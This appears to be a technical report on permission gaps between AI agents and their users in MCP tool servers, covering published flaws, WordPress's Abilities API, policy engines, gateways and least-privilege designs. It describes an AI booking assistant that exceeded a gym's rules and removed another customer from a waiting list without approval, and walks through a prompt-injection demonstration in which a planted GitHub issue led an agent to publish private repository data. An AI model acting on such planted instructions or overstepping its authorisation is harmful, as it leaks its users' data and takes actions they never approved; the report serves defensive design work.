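The researchers reported the flaw on January 5, 2026, and the project published its advisory in May. Version 0.8.6 contains the fix, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-45350 Detail*. RedGem's *Open WebUI* lists a score of 7.1. Arawa's *CVE-2026-45350* (2026) lists the exploitation status as "poc" (proof of concept), meaning that a demonstration exists but no attacks are known.

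### Data from other organizations in Asana

Asana's case is the least well explained. The company offers a tool server for its project-tracking software, and on June 4, 2025 it found a bug that could show one customer's data to another. Asana told customers that the bug could have "exposed certain information from your Asana domain to other Asana MCP users", according to a notice quoted by the security company UpGuard (2025).

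The data could include tasks, comments, team details and uploaded files. Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) reports Asana's estimate that the incident affected about 1,000 customers. The exposure lasted about a month, according to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*. Mashable (2025) reported that Asana took the server offline and repaired the code, told customers on June 16 and had the server running again by June 17.

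According to several reports, the exposure was limited to data within the MCP user's permissions. "The MCP user" is presumably the user whose data leaked, which would mean a stranger could see at most what that user could. It cannot be the person who saw the data, because people who see only what their own permissions allow haven't seen anything they shouldn't.

Asana said no outside attack caused the incident, but the public accounts do not explain the fault in the code. Mixing up users' tokens could cause this, as could failing to check which organization a task belongs to. The case shows a permission gap between organizations, but developers can learn little from it about which check to add.

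### Which cases are confused deputies

The term "confused deputy", read loosely, covers almost every case here. Jenkins can always start a build, so it used a power that Ana lacked, which is enough to meet the definition from Siu and colleagues. But if every missing check counts, the term no longer helps anyone choose a repair.

A narrower test, suggested by Hardy's compiler, is whether the program held authority from a second source and used it for the requester. Obot and Open WebUI meet this test because both stored credentials for other services and used them on behalf of people with no right to them. The outside service received a valid credential and could not detect that the program was using it for the wrong person.

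Jenkins, AI Engine and nginx-ui were each missing a check. Their tool servers had no second service to mislead, and adding the right check in the right place fixed each fault completely. AI Engine does have one feature that resembles a deputy. The code Wordfence published shows that, both before and after the repair, the plugin treats anyone who presents its fixed access token as an administrator. This is intended, but a site owner who gives the token to several people gives them all an administrator's powers.

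ServiceNow's case is an authentication failure. MITRE's record lists it under "execution with unnecessary privileges", which describes the powerful example agent better than the impersonation. Classifying Asana's case would require knowing its cause.

Developers can fix a plain missing check only by adding it where it is missing, but they can also address a confused deputy by changing the credential it uses. If Obot had called the personnel system with each employee's own token, that system could have refused the request even though the gateway let it through. A stored credential with full rights, like the administrative database key in the Supabase demonstration, removes this second defense.

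None of the published accounts depends on prompt injection. In the six cases with a known cause, a person could have exploited the flaw deliberately, without any error by a language model. Asking users to confirm sensitive tool calls would therefore not have prevented anyone from exploiting these flaws.

### What advisories can and cannot show about frequency

These cases show that permission gaps occur in widely used software, but not how common they are. Estimating that would require knowing how many tool servers researchers had checked for this kind of fault without finding it, and published advisories don't cover those servers.

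Advisories also cover some kinds of software much better than others. Open-source projects such as Jenkins have public code and an established routine for announcing flaws, while a company that builds a tool server for its own employees can fix a gap without telling anyone outside. Asana's case is public because the company had to warn its customers, and none of the reports about it include a CVE number.

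The cases also don't show that agent-facing interfaces are worse than human-facing ones. The June 2026 Jenkins advisory that reported the fourth MCP tool also reported missing or incorrect permission checks in seven other plugins, all in ordinary web addresses unrelated to AI agents. The October 2025 advisory listed four such plugins besides the MCP one. To compare the two kinds of interface fairly, a researcher would have to count the tools and web addresses that need a check and find what share of each lacks one.

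The number of advisories also depends on how hard people look for flaws. Two Wordfence pages list the ten most recent AI Engine flaws as of different dates. The list in Wordfence's *AI Engine 2.8.0* (2025) runs from July 2025 to May 2026, and the later one runs from September 23 to October 30, 2026. Ten flaws therefore took about ten months to accumulate in the first list and less than six weeks in the second. The plugin may have become less secure, but it may also have attracted more researchers, or researchers with better tools. Many of the flaws on both lists are unrelated to the tool server.

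Some evidence suggests that searching for flaws has increased. Wordfence was paying double rewards for some serious flaws in the summer of 2025, and the European Commission sponsors a reward program that produced several of the June 2026 Jenkins reports. AI systems have also begun to find flaws. An AI agent built by GitHub Security Lab discovered the Open WebUI flaw, which two researchers then reviewed, and Jenkins credits a security company working with Claude for one of its June reports. As such tools spread, the number of published gaps could rise even while the software improves.

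Repeated flaws are a little more informative. GitLab's *Advisories for Maven/Io.jenkins.plugins/Mcp-Server package* lists two advisories for the Jenkins plugin, both for missing permission checks. AI Engine had the same kind of fault again after its first repair. This suggests that a project that fixes checks one at a time can still miss others, which is the main argument for defining permissions once for every interface. But two products are weak evidence, and researchers tend to return to software where someone has already found a flaw.

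The exploitation records call for caution too. An attack on nginx-ui leaves a changed configuration that an administrator may notice. But an employee who starts a Jenkins build without permission leaves what looks like an ordinary build, and when an employee reads personnel records through Obot, the outside service's log may show only Obot. The absence of known attacks is therefore weaker evidence that the Jenkins and Obot flaws were never exploited than it would be for nginx-ui. A project that discovers such a gap should search its own logs for calls that the policy would have refused, if it recorded who made them.

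## Defining a permission once for every interface

Jenkins repaired three MCP tools in October 2025 and a fourth eight months later, because every tool needed its own permission check and the developers had missed one. WordPress 6.9 introduced the Abilities API, which lets plugin developers define an operation, called an "ability", once together with its permission check (WordPress, 2025). WordPress runs that check whichever interface the call comes through, so developers don't need to write a separate one for each interface.

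### One check behind several routes

An ability has a name, a description of its inputs and outputs, and two functions. The execute callback performs the action, and the permission callback checks whether the current user may perform it. According to WordPress' *From Abilities to AI Agents*, code can run a registered ability from PHP (the language WordPress is written in), from JavaScript in the browser, or through the REST interface, which accepts web requests from outside programs. An official plugin, the MCP Adapter, also makes abilities available to AI agents as MCP tools.

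Without abilities, each route needs its own code. WordPress (2025) gives the example of a plugin that lists all the addresses on a site. To make the list available to outside services, its developer would have to register a new REST route and write a function to handle requests to it. Each extra route is another place where a developer can forget a permission check. An ability is harder to leave unprotected because the permission callback has been mandatory since an early test version, according to the changelog in WordPress' *Abilities API*.

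WordPress's own example is an ability called "export users", which produces a spreadsheet file of user data. Its permission callback checks whether the current user has the `export` capability. In WordPress, a capability is a named permission that comes with a user's role, which is different from the capabilities that Hardy recommended. Suppose the company with the bug tracker also runs a WordPress site, where Chloe has the `export` capability and Ana does not. Both ask their agents to export the users. In version 7.1, WordPress (2026) handles each call in this order:

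1. Plugins can intercept the call and return a result of their own, which ends the process.
2. WordPress fills in any default inputs and checks that the inputs have the right format.
3. WordPress runs the permission callback. It returns true for Chloe and false for Ana, so Ana's call stops here.
4. WordPress runs the execute callback, which creates Chloe's file.
5. WordPress checks the format of the output and returns it.

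If Ana writes a script that calls the ability through the REST interface, she gets the same refusal, because WordPress uses the ability's permission callback there too. Neither user has a permission gap for this ability.

The callback can check permissions correctly only if WordPress can identify the caller. On the web pages, WordPress identifies the user from the browser session. For remote agents, WordPress's *MCP Adapter* (2025) describes a plan to use application passwords, which users create for individual programs, and then apply the user's existing capabilities. The adapter runs inside WordPress and needs no service account, so Ana's agent acts as Ana if it connects with one of her application passwords.

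An ability protects only the routes that call it. If the plugin also has an export page that calls the export function directly, that page needs its own check. Most of WordPress predates abilities. Version 6.9 shipped with only three, which return information about the site, the current user and the server environment. Version 7.2, due in December 2026, is planned to add abilities for querying content and users and for reading settings. So most of what people do on WordPress's administration pages probably doesn't go through an ability yet.

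Older pages and new abilities can still follow the same policy when each has its own check. If both check for the `export` capability, an administrator who takes it away from Chloe blocks her from using either. The remaining risk is that one of them checks for the wrong capability or for none.

### Exposure is not authorization

Registering an ability doesn't make it visible to outside programs. Before version 7.1, developers set `show_in_rest` to offer an ability through the REST interface and used a separate setting for MCP. In *Add meta.public as a single flag to control ability exposure defaults*, the WordPress contributor gziolo argued that developers were repeating the same intention in every registration. There was also no shared way to mark an ability as intended for outside programs, so new kinds of interface had no such marking to use as their default.

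Version 7.1 added a general setting called `public`. For the REST interface, WordPress uses `show_in_rest` if the developer has set it, `public` if only that is set, and false if neither is. The MCP Adapter follows the same order, with `mcp.public` in place of `show_in_rest`. Two rows of WordPress's published table show how this works. The last column adds the result for the adapter's default server, assuming the developer has not set `mcp.public`.

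| Developer's settings | Offered through REST? | Offered to agents? |
|---|---|---|
| `public` true, `show_in_rest` false | No | Yes |
| `show_in_rest` true, `public` not set | Yes | No |

In the first row, REST uses its specific setting, while agents use the general value. WordPress treats an explicit false as a set value, not a missing one. Otherwise it would fall back to `public` and expose an ability that the developer had withheld. In the second row, the developer has opted in only to REST, so agents get the default, false.

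A volunteer tested the change before its release and reported on gziolo's ticket that all nine tests of the new setting and all 360 tests of the Abilities API had passed. This is good evidence that the setting works as designed, but the tests don't cover whether plugin developers write correct permission callbacks.

When WordPress announced the setting, it said that the MCP Adapter would follow it from the adapter's next release, and the adapter now does. According to WordPress's documentation for version 0.7.2, current in early December 2026, developers should expose an ability with either `public` or `mcp.public`. Sharma (2026), in *Official WordPress MCP Adapter Review (2026)*, found that this already worked in version 0.7.1.

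Some sites may still behave differently because other plugins can include an old copy of the adapter. Sharma reports that the shop plugin WooCommerce still listed the adapter's 0.3 series in November 2026. The setting given in WordPress's earlier guide was `mcp.public`, so an old copy would probably hide an ability marked only `public`. That would be inconvenient but would not create a permission gap.

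WordPress' *MCP Adapter* explains that on WordPress 6.9 and 7.0, the adapter follows `public`, but the REST interface still requires `show_in_rest`. A developer who sets only `public` there makes the ability available to agents but not to REST scripts. This is not a permission gap either, because the policy is in the permission callback, which both interfaces share.

The announcement's section "Exposure is not authorisation" warns developers not to treat any exposure setting as a security boundary. The name `public` could easily mislead them, since the setting doesn't make an ability available to everyone. Ana's agent may find "export users" in its list and still be refused when it calls the ability. Hiding the ability from the list would not replace the permission check, as Obot's gateway flaw showed.

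The MCP Access screen in WordPress's AI plugin, an experimental feature announced in October (WordPress, *AI Contributor Weekly Summary*, 2026), lets site owners choose which abilities agents can see. This helps keep an agent's options short, but the permission callback still has to decide who may use each ability.

### Where differences can remain

A developer can satisfy the requirement for a permission callback with `__return_true`, a built-in function that returns true for everyone. Ana could then export the users through every route. Because every route would give the same result, only a comparison with the policy would reveal the gap. Sharma, who works for the hosting company InstaWP, writes that its support staff have seen teams spend an hour examining an MCP connection when the fault was a callback of this kind. InstaWP sells a competing tool server, but the account is plausible because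 the mistake is easy to make.

Callbacks can also be too coarse. A sample ability in the WordPress documentation lets the caller retrieve published posts, drafts or private posts. Whichever kind the caller requests, the permission callback checks only for the `read` capability, which every logged-in account has. WordPress passes the inputs to the callback, so developers who adapt the sample should make the callback check which kind of post the caller wants.

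These checks matter more because the adapter's default server admits any logged-in user. Sharma found that it requires only the `read` capability, so even a subscriber can connect, although site owners can raise the requirement. Each ability's permission callback provides a second check after the user connects. The AI Engine plugin also let subscribers in, but it had no second check.

The development code for version 7.2 separates the two kinds of check. In WordPress' *abilities-api.php*, a developer lists the capabilities that every call requires and uses the callback only for conditions that depend on the inputs. In this version, "export users" accepts a role, such as "subscriber" or "administrator", as an input. Suppose the company wants to let Chloe export subscribers but not administrators. The developer would require the `export` capability for every call and have the callback check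 the requested role.

A list of required capabilities also lets WordPress work out which abilities to show a user without running any callbacks. The list may not appear in WordPress 7.2, however. According to notes from a meeting on November 11, 2026, one contributor suggested withdrawing a proposed change to how abilities define permissions if it didn't get enough feedback before the release.

Plugins can also change the result of a permission check through a filter, added in WordPress 7.1, that runs just after the permission callback. The filter applies to every route that checks the ability's permissions, so a site owner can use it to add one rule for all of them. WordPress's sample filter keeps any refusal and also requires the user to be an administrator, so it can only narrow access. But another filter could return true after the callback has refused, and so grant access. WordPress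 warns developers to take particular care with this.

The filter in the first step of a call bypasses the permission check. WordPress suggests it for tasks such as rate limiting or returning a stored result. A plugin that stores results without separating them by user could give Ana the file from Chloe's earlier export. WordPress therefore advises developers to use the filter only for narrow decisions that don't depend on the user's permissions.

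Some routes ignore the exposure settings. A custom MCP server offers whichever abilities its developer lists, with or without the `public` flag. WP-CLI, the command-line tool, lists every registered ability. Exposure settings were never meant to enforce the policy, so neither route is a permission gap in itself. But a developer who relied on those settings to hide an ability with a carelessly written callback would have a gap on both routes.

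A more serious difference comes from the account the agent uses. The sample settings in WordPress's guide connect the agent as an administrator, both locally and over the web. If Ana's agent connects this way, the permission callback works correctly but checks the administrator's capabilities instead of Ana's. It finds the `export` capability and permits the export. The same guide recommends a dedicated account with limited capabilities, so readers have to change the samples to follow this advice.

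For a local connection, the settings contain only the administrator's username. People who can run WP-CLI on the site's computer can usually change its files or database anyway, so the lack of a password is a smaller risk than it seems. But the settings give an agent the administrator's capabilities even if its user wanted help with only one small task.

Agents can also reach WordPress without abilities. An experimental feature called WebMCP, released in October 2026, lets an agent in the browser edit and publish posts using the editor's own functions. The person's browser session and the editor's ordinary permission checks presumably apply, but hiding an ability on the MCP Access screen may not block the equivalent action in the editor.

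### Rules kept outside the application

WordPress can share a check between routes because they all lead to one application. A company whose tracker, wiki and payroll system are separate programs has no such common point. It can instead keep its rules in a policy engine, a program that evaluates permission rules for other programs. It can also put a gateway in front of its tool servers and apply rules there. The options differ in what they can see and how a request can avoid them:

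| Where the rule is | What it can see | Routes that avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| A WordPress permission callback | The user, the inputs and the site's own data | Code that performs the action without calling the ability |
| A policy engine, such as Cedar or Open Policy Agent | What the application sends, plus any data loaded into the engine | Code that doesn't consult the engine |
| An engine that applications consult through AuthZEN | The user, action and resource, plus any context the application adds | Code that doesn't consult the engine |
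| Amazon's AgentCore gateway | The user's token, the tool's name and its inputs | Web pages, libraries, direct connections to the tool server, and MCP prompts and resources |

Cedar and Open Policy Agent (OPA) are both open source. Amazon Web Services developed Cedar specifically for permissions. OPA is more general, and companies also use it for tasks such as checking server configurations before deployment. With either engine, the application describes a request, the engine returns a decision, and the application must act on it.

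Suppose the tracker sends the engine Ana's name, the action "read" and ticket 52 with its topic, "payroll". A rule can then refuse payroll tickets to everyone except Chloe. If the tracker sends the ticket's number without its topic, the engine can't recognize a payroll ticket unless someone loads the topics separately and keeps them up to date.

When several programs call the same policy engine, the company can change a rule for all of them in one place. An engine would not have prevented the Jenkins flaws by itself, because tools that lacked a permission check could just as easily have lacked a call to the engine.

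Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a request overrides any that permit it. Adding a forbidding rule can therefore never widen access. In Obot, by contrast, approval from a second check apparently overrode a refusal from the first.

AWS says that people can read Cedar's rules and that software can prove things about them through automated reasoning. Developers can use this to check whether a revised set of rules permits anything that the old set refused. The proof covers only the rules, so it won't reveal a tool that bypasses them.

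Policy engines expect requests in different formats, so a company that changes engines may have to rewrite its permission checks. AuthZEN, a standard from the OpenID Foundation, gives applications a common format. The tracker could use it to find out whether Ana may read ticket 52:

```json
{
  "subject": { "type": "user", "id": "ana" },
  "action": { "name": "read" },
  "resource": { "type": "ticket", "id": "52" }
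}
```

The engine would reply with `"decision": false`. The request's fields correspond closely to the sets used for the tracker, because the question is whether (read, 52) is in H(Ana). The web page and the tool server can send the same request and get the same answer. AuthZEN doesn't specify how to write the rules, and it can't make an application send the request or enforce the answer.

AuthZed, a separate company with a similar name, sells a permission system. Its *MCP authorization patterns* recommends checking permissions inside the application each time an agent calls a tool. The system stores relationships, such as which team Ana belongs to and which projects that team owns, and follows them to determine access. AuthZed says this takes milliseconds but gives no measurements.

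### Gateways in front of tool servers

AuthZed argues that a gateway can't tell whether a particular person may use a tool on a particular database row. Amazon's AgentCore, a set of services for running AI agents, shows that this is partly right. Its gateway sits between agents and their tools. Since March 2026, companies have been able to attach Cedar rules to the gateway without changing the agents' code, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). They can write the rules in ordinary English, and AgentCore converts them to Cedar.

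AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the example of a refund tool that only a user named John may use, and only for refunds of $500 or less. When an agent calls the tool, the gateway takes the username from the user's token and the amount from the tool's inputs, then checks both against the rule. Because this gateway reads the inputs, AuthZed's description of a gateway that reads only a valid token and a general address is too broad.

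The example also contains a small mistake. The rule permits only amounts below 500, so it would block a refund of exactly $500, which the stated policy allows. This error narrows John's access, so it creates no permission gap, but the opposite error would. A company that writes rules in English should test the Cedar version with values at the limit and just above it.

AuthZed's objection is stronger when permission depends on information that isn't in the call. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, AgentCore generates the vocabulary for its rules from the gateway's list of tools. That list can show that a tool takes a ticket number, but it doesn't include each ticket's topic. A rule could deny Ana access to ticket 52 by number, but someone would have to update the rule whenever the company created another payroll ticket. The tracker already has the topics, so it is a better place for this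 check.

How a tool server names its tools also affects what a gateway can do. The MCP Adapter's default server has one tool that runs any exposed ability and takes the ability's name as an input. If the company put a gateway in front of this server, a rule based only on tool names could not distinguish exporting users from reading the site's title. The rule would also have to check the inputs. A custom server that presents each ability as a separate tool would be easier to control.

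AgentCore's rules apply only to tools. The Model Context Protocol also has resources, which are data an application can read, and prompts, which are prepared instructions. According to AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore*, the gateway allows requests for both regardless of the rules. If the tracker offered tickets both through a reading tool and as resources, a rule on the tool would not stop Ana from reading ticket 52 as a resource. The tracker would have to refuse that request itself.

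The rules are also less precise for tool lists. When a user requests the list, there is no refund amount yet, so the gateway can't apply the $500 limit. John may see the refund tool and still be refused a $600 refund.

The largest limitation of a gateway is that it controls only the traffic that passes through it. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a check on every request through the gateway, but Ana's visits to the web page and her Python script don't go through it. An agent that connects directly to the tool server also avoids the rules. A gateway can therefore restrict agents more than the policy does, for instance by blocking deletion for all agents, but it doesn't give the two interfaces a shared permission check.

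A company that relies on a gateway should configure its tool servers to refuse connections from anywhere else. It can verify this with a test like the one nginx-ui added after its flaw. The test sends a request straight to the tool server with Ana's valid token and passes only if the server refuses it. The token has to be valid so that only the block on direct connections can cause the refusal.

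## Whether agents should have fewer permissions than their users

A gateway that stops every agent from deleting tickets creates no permission gap, but it leaves Chloe's agent with fewer permissions than Chloe. Some developers would give an agent exactly its user's permissions, so that G(u) = H(u), while others would give it only the permissions in H(u) that its task needs.

### The case for equal permissions

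In *AI Agents Security*, the software blogger Ayende argues that an agent should have the same permissions as the user it represents. He tells developers to treat the agent as an untrusted outsider, even if they built it themselves. In his example of an online shop, the agent can read the customer's invoices and search the product catalog, but it can make changes only through the shop's programming interface, where the usual business rules apply. If a customer under 18 tries to buy alcohol through the agent, the shop's code refuses the purchase, so the shop doesn't have to rely on the language model to refuse it.

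Giving an agent the same permissions as its user is easy to explain and audit. Developers don't need a second policy, and an auditor can find out what an agent may do by looking up its user's role. If a customer persuades a shop's agent to look for a neighbor's orders, the customer gets nothing, because the agent has no access to them.

Ayende concluded that an agent can't do any damage that its user couldn't do. Commenters replied that an agent might do things its user could do but never would. One pointed out that an agent could pick up hostile instructions from other customers' product reviews. Ayende accepted that security problems remain, but distinguished risks to the user from risks to the system. A scammer who tricks a bank's customer into buying gift cards harms the customer, while one who tricks a teller can harm the bank.

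That distinction works for a shop, where customers can change little beyond their own accounts. Another commenter noted that it works less well inside a company. Chloe is in the teller's position because she can delete everyone's tickets and read about payroll. Someone who misleads her agent can therefore harm the whole company.

### The case for narrower permissions

In *The Agent Access Model*, written for the network company Cloudflare, Silverlock argues that an agent should have only the authority it needs for its current task. One reason is that an agent that can query a database and send data out of the company could copy a whole table before monitoring designed for people reacts. Another is that text the agent reads can mislead it. *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026), which sets out Google's plans for controlling access, likewise describes giving an agent all its user's permissions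 as a new opening for attackers, because users often have more permissions than they need.

Some evidence suggests that users hold far more permissions than they use. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's analysis of cloud systems, in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions. Unused permissions do little harm while nobody thinks to use them, but an agent may try them when its first approach fails.

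An agent can also miss warnings that a person would see. If the tracker's web page shows Chloe a ticket's title and asks her to confirm the deletion, she may notice that she has chosen the wrong ticket. An agent that calls `delete_ticket` bypasses that page.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government security agency, drew attention to a news report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes. The assistant reserved classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. Its user hadn't approved the removal, and the assistant couldn't undo it. If the booking system had enforced the gym's rules, it would presumably have refused both changes, whoever requested them. The incident is therefore better evidence that agents try things people usually don't than that agents need fewer permissions than their users.

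Government guidance favors narrower permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends giving each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs for approved tasks. It also advises organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive work.

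WordPress recommends giving agents a dedicated, limited account, which follows the same idea. But that account can still have more permissions than some users. If it can edit posts, a subscriber could use the agent to make edits they aren't allowed to make themselves.

Requiring both the user and the agent to have permission avoids this problem. In an example from Red Hat's *When an AI agent acts on your behalf* (2026), a user named Bob can read three of five documents himself but only two through a particular agent. Silverlock adds the task to this overlap. If A is again the agent's own set of permissions and T is the set approved for the task, Chloe's agent gets at most

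H(Chloe) ∩ A ∩ T.

Equal permissions are also hard to define for an agent that serves several people at once. If Ana and Chloe share an agent in a chat channel, it could use Chloe's permissions to read ticket 52 and reveal the contents in an answer to Ana. Limiting the agent to what both may read prevents this, but makes the agent less useful to Chloe. Silverlock says he isn't comfortable claiming that anyone can build a complete solution today.

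### A leak without a permission gap

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) directly tests giving an agent the same permissions as its user. The security company's researchers set up a GitHub account with one public repository and several private ones, then connected an AI agent to it through GitHub's official tool server. Anyone can post an issue on a public repository, and the researchers posted one that contained instructions for AI agents. When the account's owner asked the agent to look at the open issues, it followed those instructions. It read the private repositories and published some of their contents, including the owner's salary and plans to move abroad, in a proposed change to the public one.

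The owner could read the issues, read the private repositories and propose changes, so every call was within H(u). Private data leaked even though the permission gap was empty. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* also reports that the demonstration did not exploit a bug in the server, and that the agent could see private data because the server works on the user's account. According to Invariant Labs, GitHub could not solve the problem by changing the server alone.

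Ayende could classify this as a risk to the user, since the account's owner suffered the loss. But private repositories often contain an employer's code, and then the employer is harmed too. Giving an agent the same permissions as its user doesn't stop a stranger from directing it to do things the user is allowed to do.

In August 2025, GitHub announced that it would check tool calls involving public repositories for credentials. This closes one common route for leaks. The check would probably not have caught the salary or the travel plans, which are private but aren't credentials.

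The researchers used Claude 4 Opus, which is no longer current, and better models may resist more attacks of this kind. But David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that training can remove the problem completely. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, he explains that a language model processes instructions and data in the same way, by predicting the next piece of text. He therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises developers to limit what a misled model can do.

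### Why the combination of tools matters

Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, attributes the GitHub leak to a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out. GitHub's server provided all three. Users can also create this combination by connecting several servers that are each harmless alone. In March 2026, the Model Context Protocol maintainers therefore described risk as a property of the session, meaning everything the agent uses and reads during one piece of work.

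Chloe's agent would have this combination if it could read customers' emails in the tracker, read ticket 52 about payroll and send replies to customers. An outsider could then send an email instructing the agent to reply with the payroll data. Removing any one of the three abilities would prevent this attack. An ordinary permission check can't detect the problem, because it covers one action on one resource at a time, and Chloe is allowed to do all three.

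Several proposals restrict an agent according to what it has already done:

| Proposal | What triggers the restriction | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant Labs' sample rule | Using one repository | Access to all other repositories for the session |
| David C's recommendation | Reading another party's text | Privileges that the other party lacks |
| Parkinson and colleagues' ceiling | Having two of the three risky properties | The chance to acquire the third |
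| Silverlock's "Trust Ratchet" | An event named in the policy, such as reading protected data | Whatever the policy lists, such as contact with outside services |

Invariant Labs' rule is simple and would have prevented the leak in its demonstration, but it would also stop an agent from copying a fix between two repositories that belong to the same user. David C's recommendation, which he takes from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, can be stricter. If the customer who wrote an email has no account in the tracker, applying his recommendation literally would stop Chloe's agent from saving even a summary.

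Parkinson and colleagues attach a price to risky combinations. In their design, an agent can borrow extra permissions for a limited time, and each loan uses up part of a budget. They define three risky properties: untrusted input, sensitive data, and a channel that can communicate outside or change something. If φ is the fraction of these that the session already has, the price rises by a factor of

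s = 1 / (1 − φ).

The value of s is 1 with none of the three, 1.5 with one, and 3 with two. The formula has no finite value for all three, and before calculating a price, the system refuses any request that would result in all three.

Giving up a permission doesn't lower φ. If Chloe's agent reads ticket 52 and then gives up its access to payroll tickets, the ticket's contents are still in the text it is working from. The session therefore keeps the "sensitive data" property until the system discards that text. The agent also can't reset φ by starting a new session itself.

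Silverlock's design follows a similar principle. In his example, an agent compares a payment company's report with two internal ledgers every night. When the agent fetches the report, the system closes the routes to outside services before any of the report reaches the language model. The agent later reads a hidden instruction in a ledger to send account records to the payment company's support desk, but the system blocks this because that route is closed. The agent can still post a summary with a fixed format to one internal channel. Silverlock acknowledges that data could leak if an approved destination were itself compromised, or if the format allowed too much information through.

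### Limits that apply only to agents

Developers can narrow an agent's access at several points. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes five, illustrated here with the tracker:

- **The tool list.** The server doesn't offer `delete_ticket` to agents.
- **The call.** The agent may use the delete tool only when the current step requires it.
- **The arguments.** The agent may edit ticket 17 but no other ticket.
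- **The returned data.** The server removes customers' phone numbers before the model sees a ticket.
- **Delegation.** If the agent gives part of its work to a second agent, the second gets only the permissions for that part.

Atlassian promises that an agent won't exceed its user's own access, and it also lets companies set narrower limits. Administrators can turn off reading, writing or searching for everyone who uses the tool server, either entirely or for individual products such as Jira. If an administrator turns off writing, Chloe can still edit a ticket on Jira's web pages. When her agent tries, she sees a message that her organization's administrator has not authorized the write permission. The message is helpful because she can see from it that approving the action again won't work.

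When an administrator allows a type of access, such as writing, Atlassian by default also allows it for permissions added later, without another review. Agents could therefore gain new ways to write that the administrator never checked. The user's own permissions still apply, so this doesn't create a permission gap, but it gradually weakens the narrower limit on agents. Administrators can change the default.

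### Tool annotations

Limits on an agent are easier to apply if its software can tell which tools are dangerous. MCP lets servers describe their tools with four behavioral annotations, introduced in March 2025. Clients can use them to decide when to ask for confirmation:

| Annotation | What it describes | Default | Possible use by a client |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Whether the tool only reads, without changing anything | False | Skip confirmation if true |
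| `destructiveHint` | Whether its changes may be destructive, not just additions | True | Show a warning if true |
| `idempotentHint` | Whether repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | False | Retry after an error if true |
| `openWorldHint` | Whether the tool deals with outside people or systems | True | Treat its results with suspicion if true |

By default, clients should assume that a tool without annotations can destroy data, that repeating a call to it is unsafe and that its results may contain untrusted text. If the tracker's developers forget to annotate a tool, users would then get extra prompts rather than miss ones they need. The maintainers say that, in practice, many servers have no annotations and clients vary in how strictly they follow the defaults.

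The annotations describe different risks, so a tool can be safe in one respect and not in another. The tracker's tool for reading tickets changes nothing, so `readOnlyHint` should be true. But some tickets contain emails from customers, so `openWorldHint` should be true as well. A client that checked only `readOnlyHint` would let the agent read an outsider's instructions without taking precautions afterwards.

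The maintainers disagreed about whether the annotations would be useful before adopting them. A server's developer can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, wondered how a client could use information it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, including a tool's display title. The maintainers compromised by calling all the annotations hints and requiring clients to distrust any that don't come from a trusted server. Each client decides how much weight to give the hints.

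Hosmer's rule is safe but stricter than necessary. If a tool is falsely labeled destructive, the user sees an extra prompt, but if it is falsely labeled read-only, the user may not see a prompt they needed. A client can therefore act on untrusted hints that call for more caution and ignore those that call for less.

In March 2026, five proposals for new annotations or related features were open, two of them drafts. GitHub and OpenAI wrote the draft on trust and sensitivity after finding gaps in their own use of MCP. The other draft covers company governance and the user interface. The three remaining proposals, at an earlier stage, would add `unsafeOutputHint`, `secretHint` and `trustedHint`. The maintainer Jonathan Hefner said of an early version of the governance draft that it wasn't clear how a client would behave differently if it received the new annotations.

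That is a good test for all five. An annotation that marks private data could pass it because, once an agent had read the data, the client could block tools that contact outsiders. But this would work only if servers labeled the data accurately. The maintainers say anyone who needs a guarantee should enforce it through authorization, network controls or a sandbox (an isolated environment for running programs).

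### Confirmation prompts and read-only modes

The most common use of annotations is to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. The Model Context Protocol specification also recommends showing the user a tool's inputs before each call, so that they can notice private data before it is sent. In the GitHub demonstration, someone who read the proposed change before approving it could have seen that it included the salary.

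By default, the application in that demonstration asked users to confirm each call. Invariant Labs says many users choose "Always Allow" instead and stop watching, but it gives no figure. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* describes this as the researchers' suspicion.

Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of the requests may have been reasonable, so this doesn't prove that the users were careless, but they had to find the few requests worth refusing among many that weren't. Silverlock compares such prompts to a Windows feature that asked people to confirm so many actions that they stopped paying attention. He would let an agent proceed without prompts inside an approved task, and ask a person only about high-risk actions or changes to what the task allows.

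A client that asks for confirmation only before dangerous calls must be able to tell which calls are dangerous. This is difficult if a server has a single tool that can run any operation, as the WordPress adapter's default server does. Atlassian's *Supported tools* instead lists three general-purpose tools, one each for read, write and destructive operations. A client could let Chloe's agent use the read tool freely and ask her to confirm each use of the destructive one.

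A read-only mode removes the tools that make changes, so the user has fewer decisions to make. The MCP maintainers report that about 17% of users enable GitHub's read-only mode. That is low for such a simple protection, though some of the other users presumably need their agents to write code, and others may have limited their tokens' permissions.

A read-only mode is more reliable against unwanted changes than against leaks. GitHub's read-only mode would have stopped the leak in the demonstration, because the agent sent the data out through a proposed change. But the agent could still have read both the malicious issue and the private repositories. If another tool in the session could send messages, the agent could have leaked the data through that tool. WordPress recommends offering mainly read-only abilities on servers that are open to the internet, but those abilities still need permission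 checks.

### When the agent has another route

An agent can bypass a restriction on a tool server if it can reach the same resource through another interface with a broader credential. This matters most for agents on a developer's computer, which often has its own command-line tools and credentials.

One reply is to restrict the credential itself, so that the service behind the tool server enforces the limit wherever the agent uses that credential. According to Parkinson and colleagues, a GitHub token that could only read the one public repository would have prevented the leak. GitHub's read-only mode, by contrast, limits only what the tool server does.

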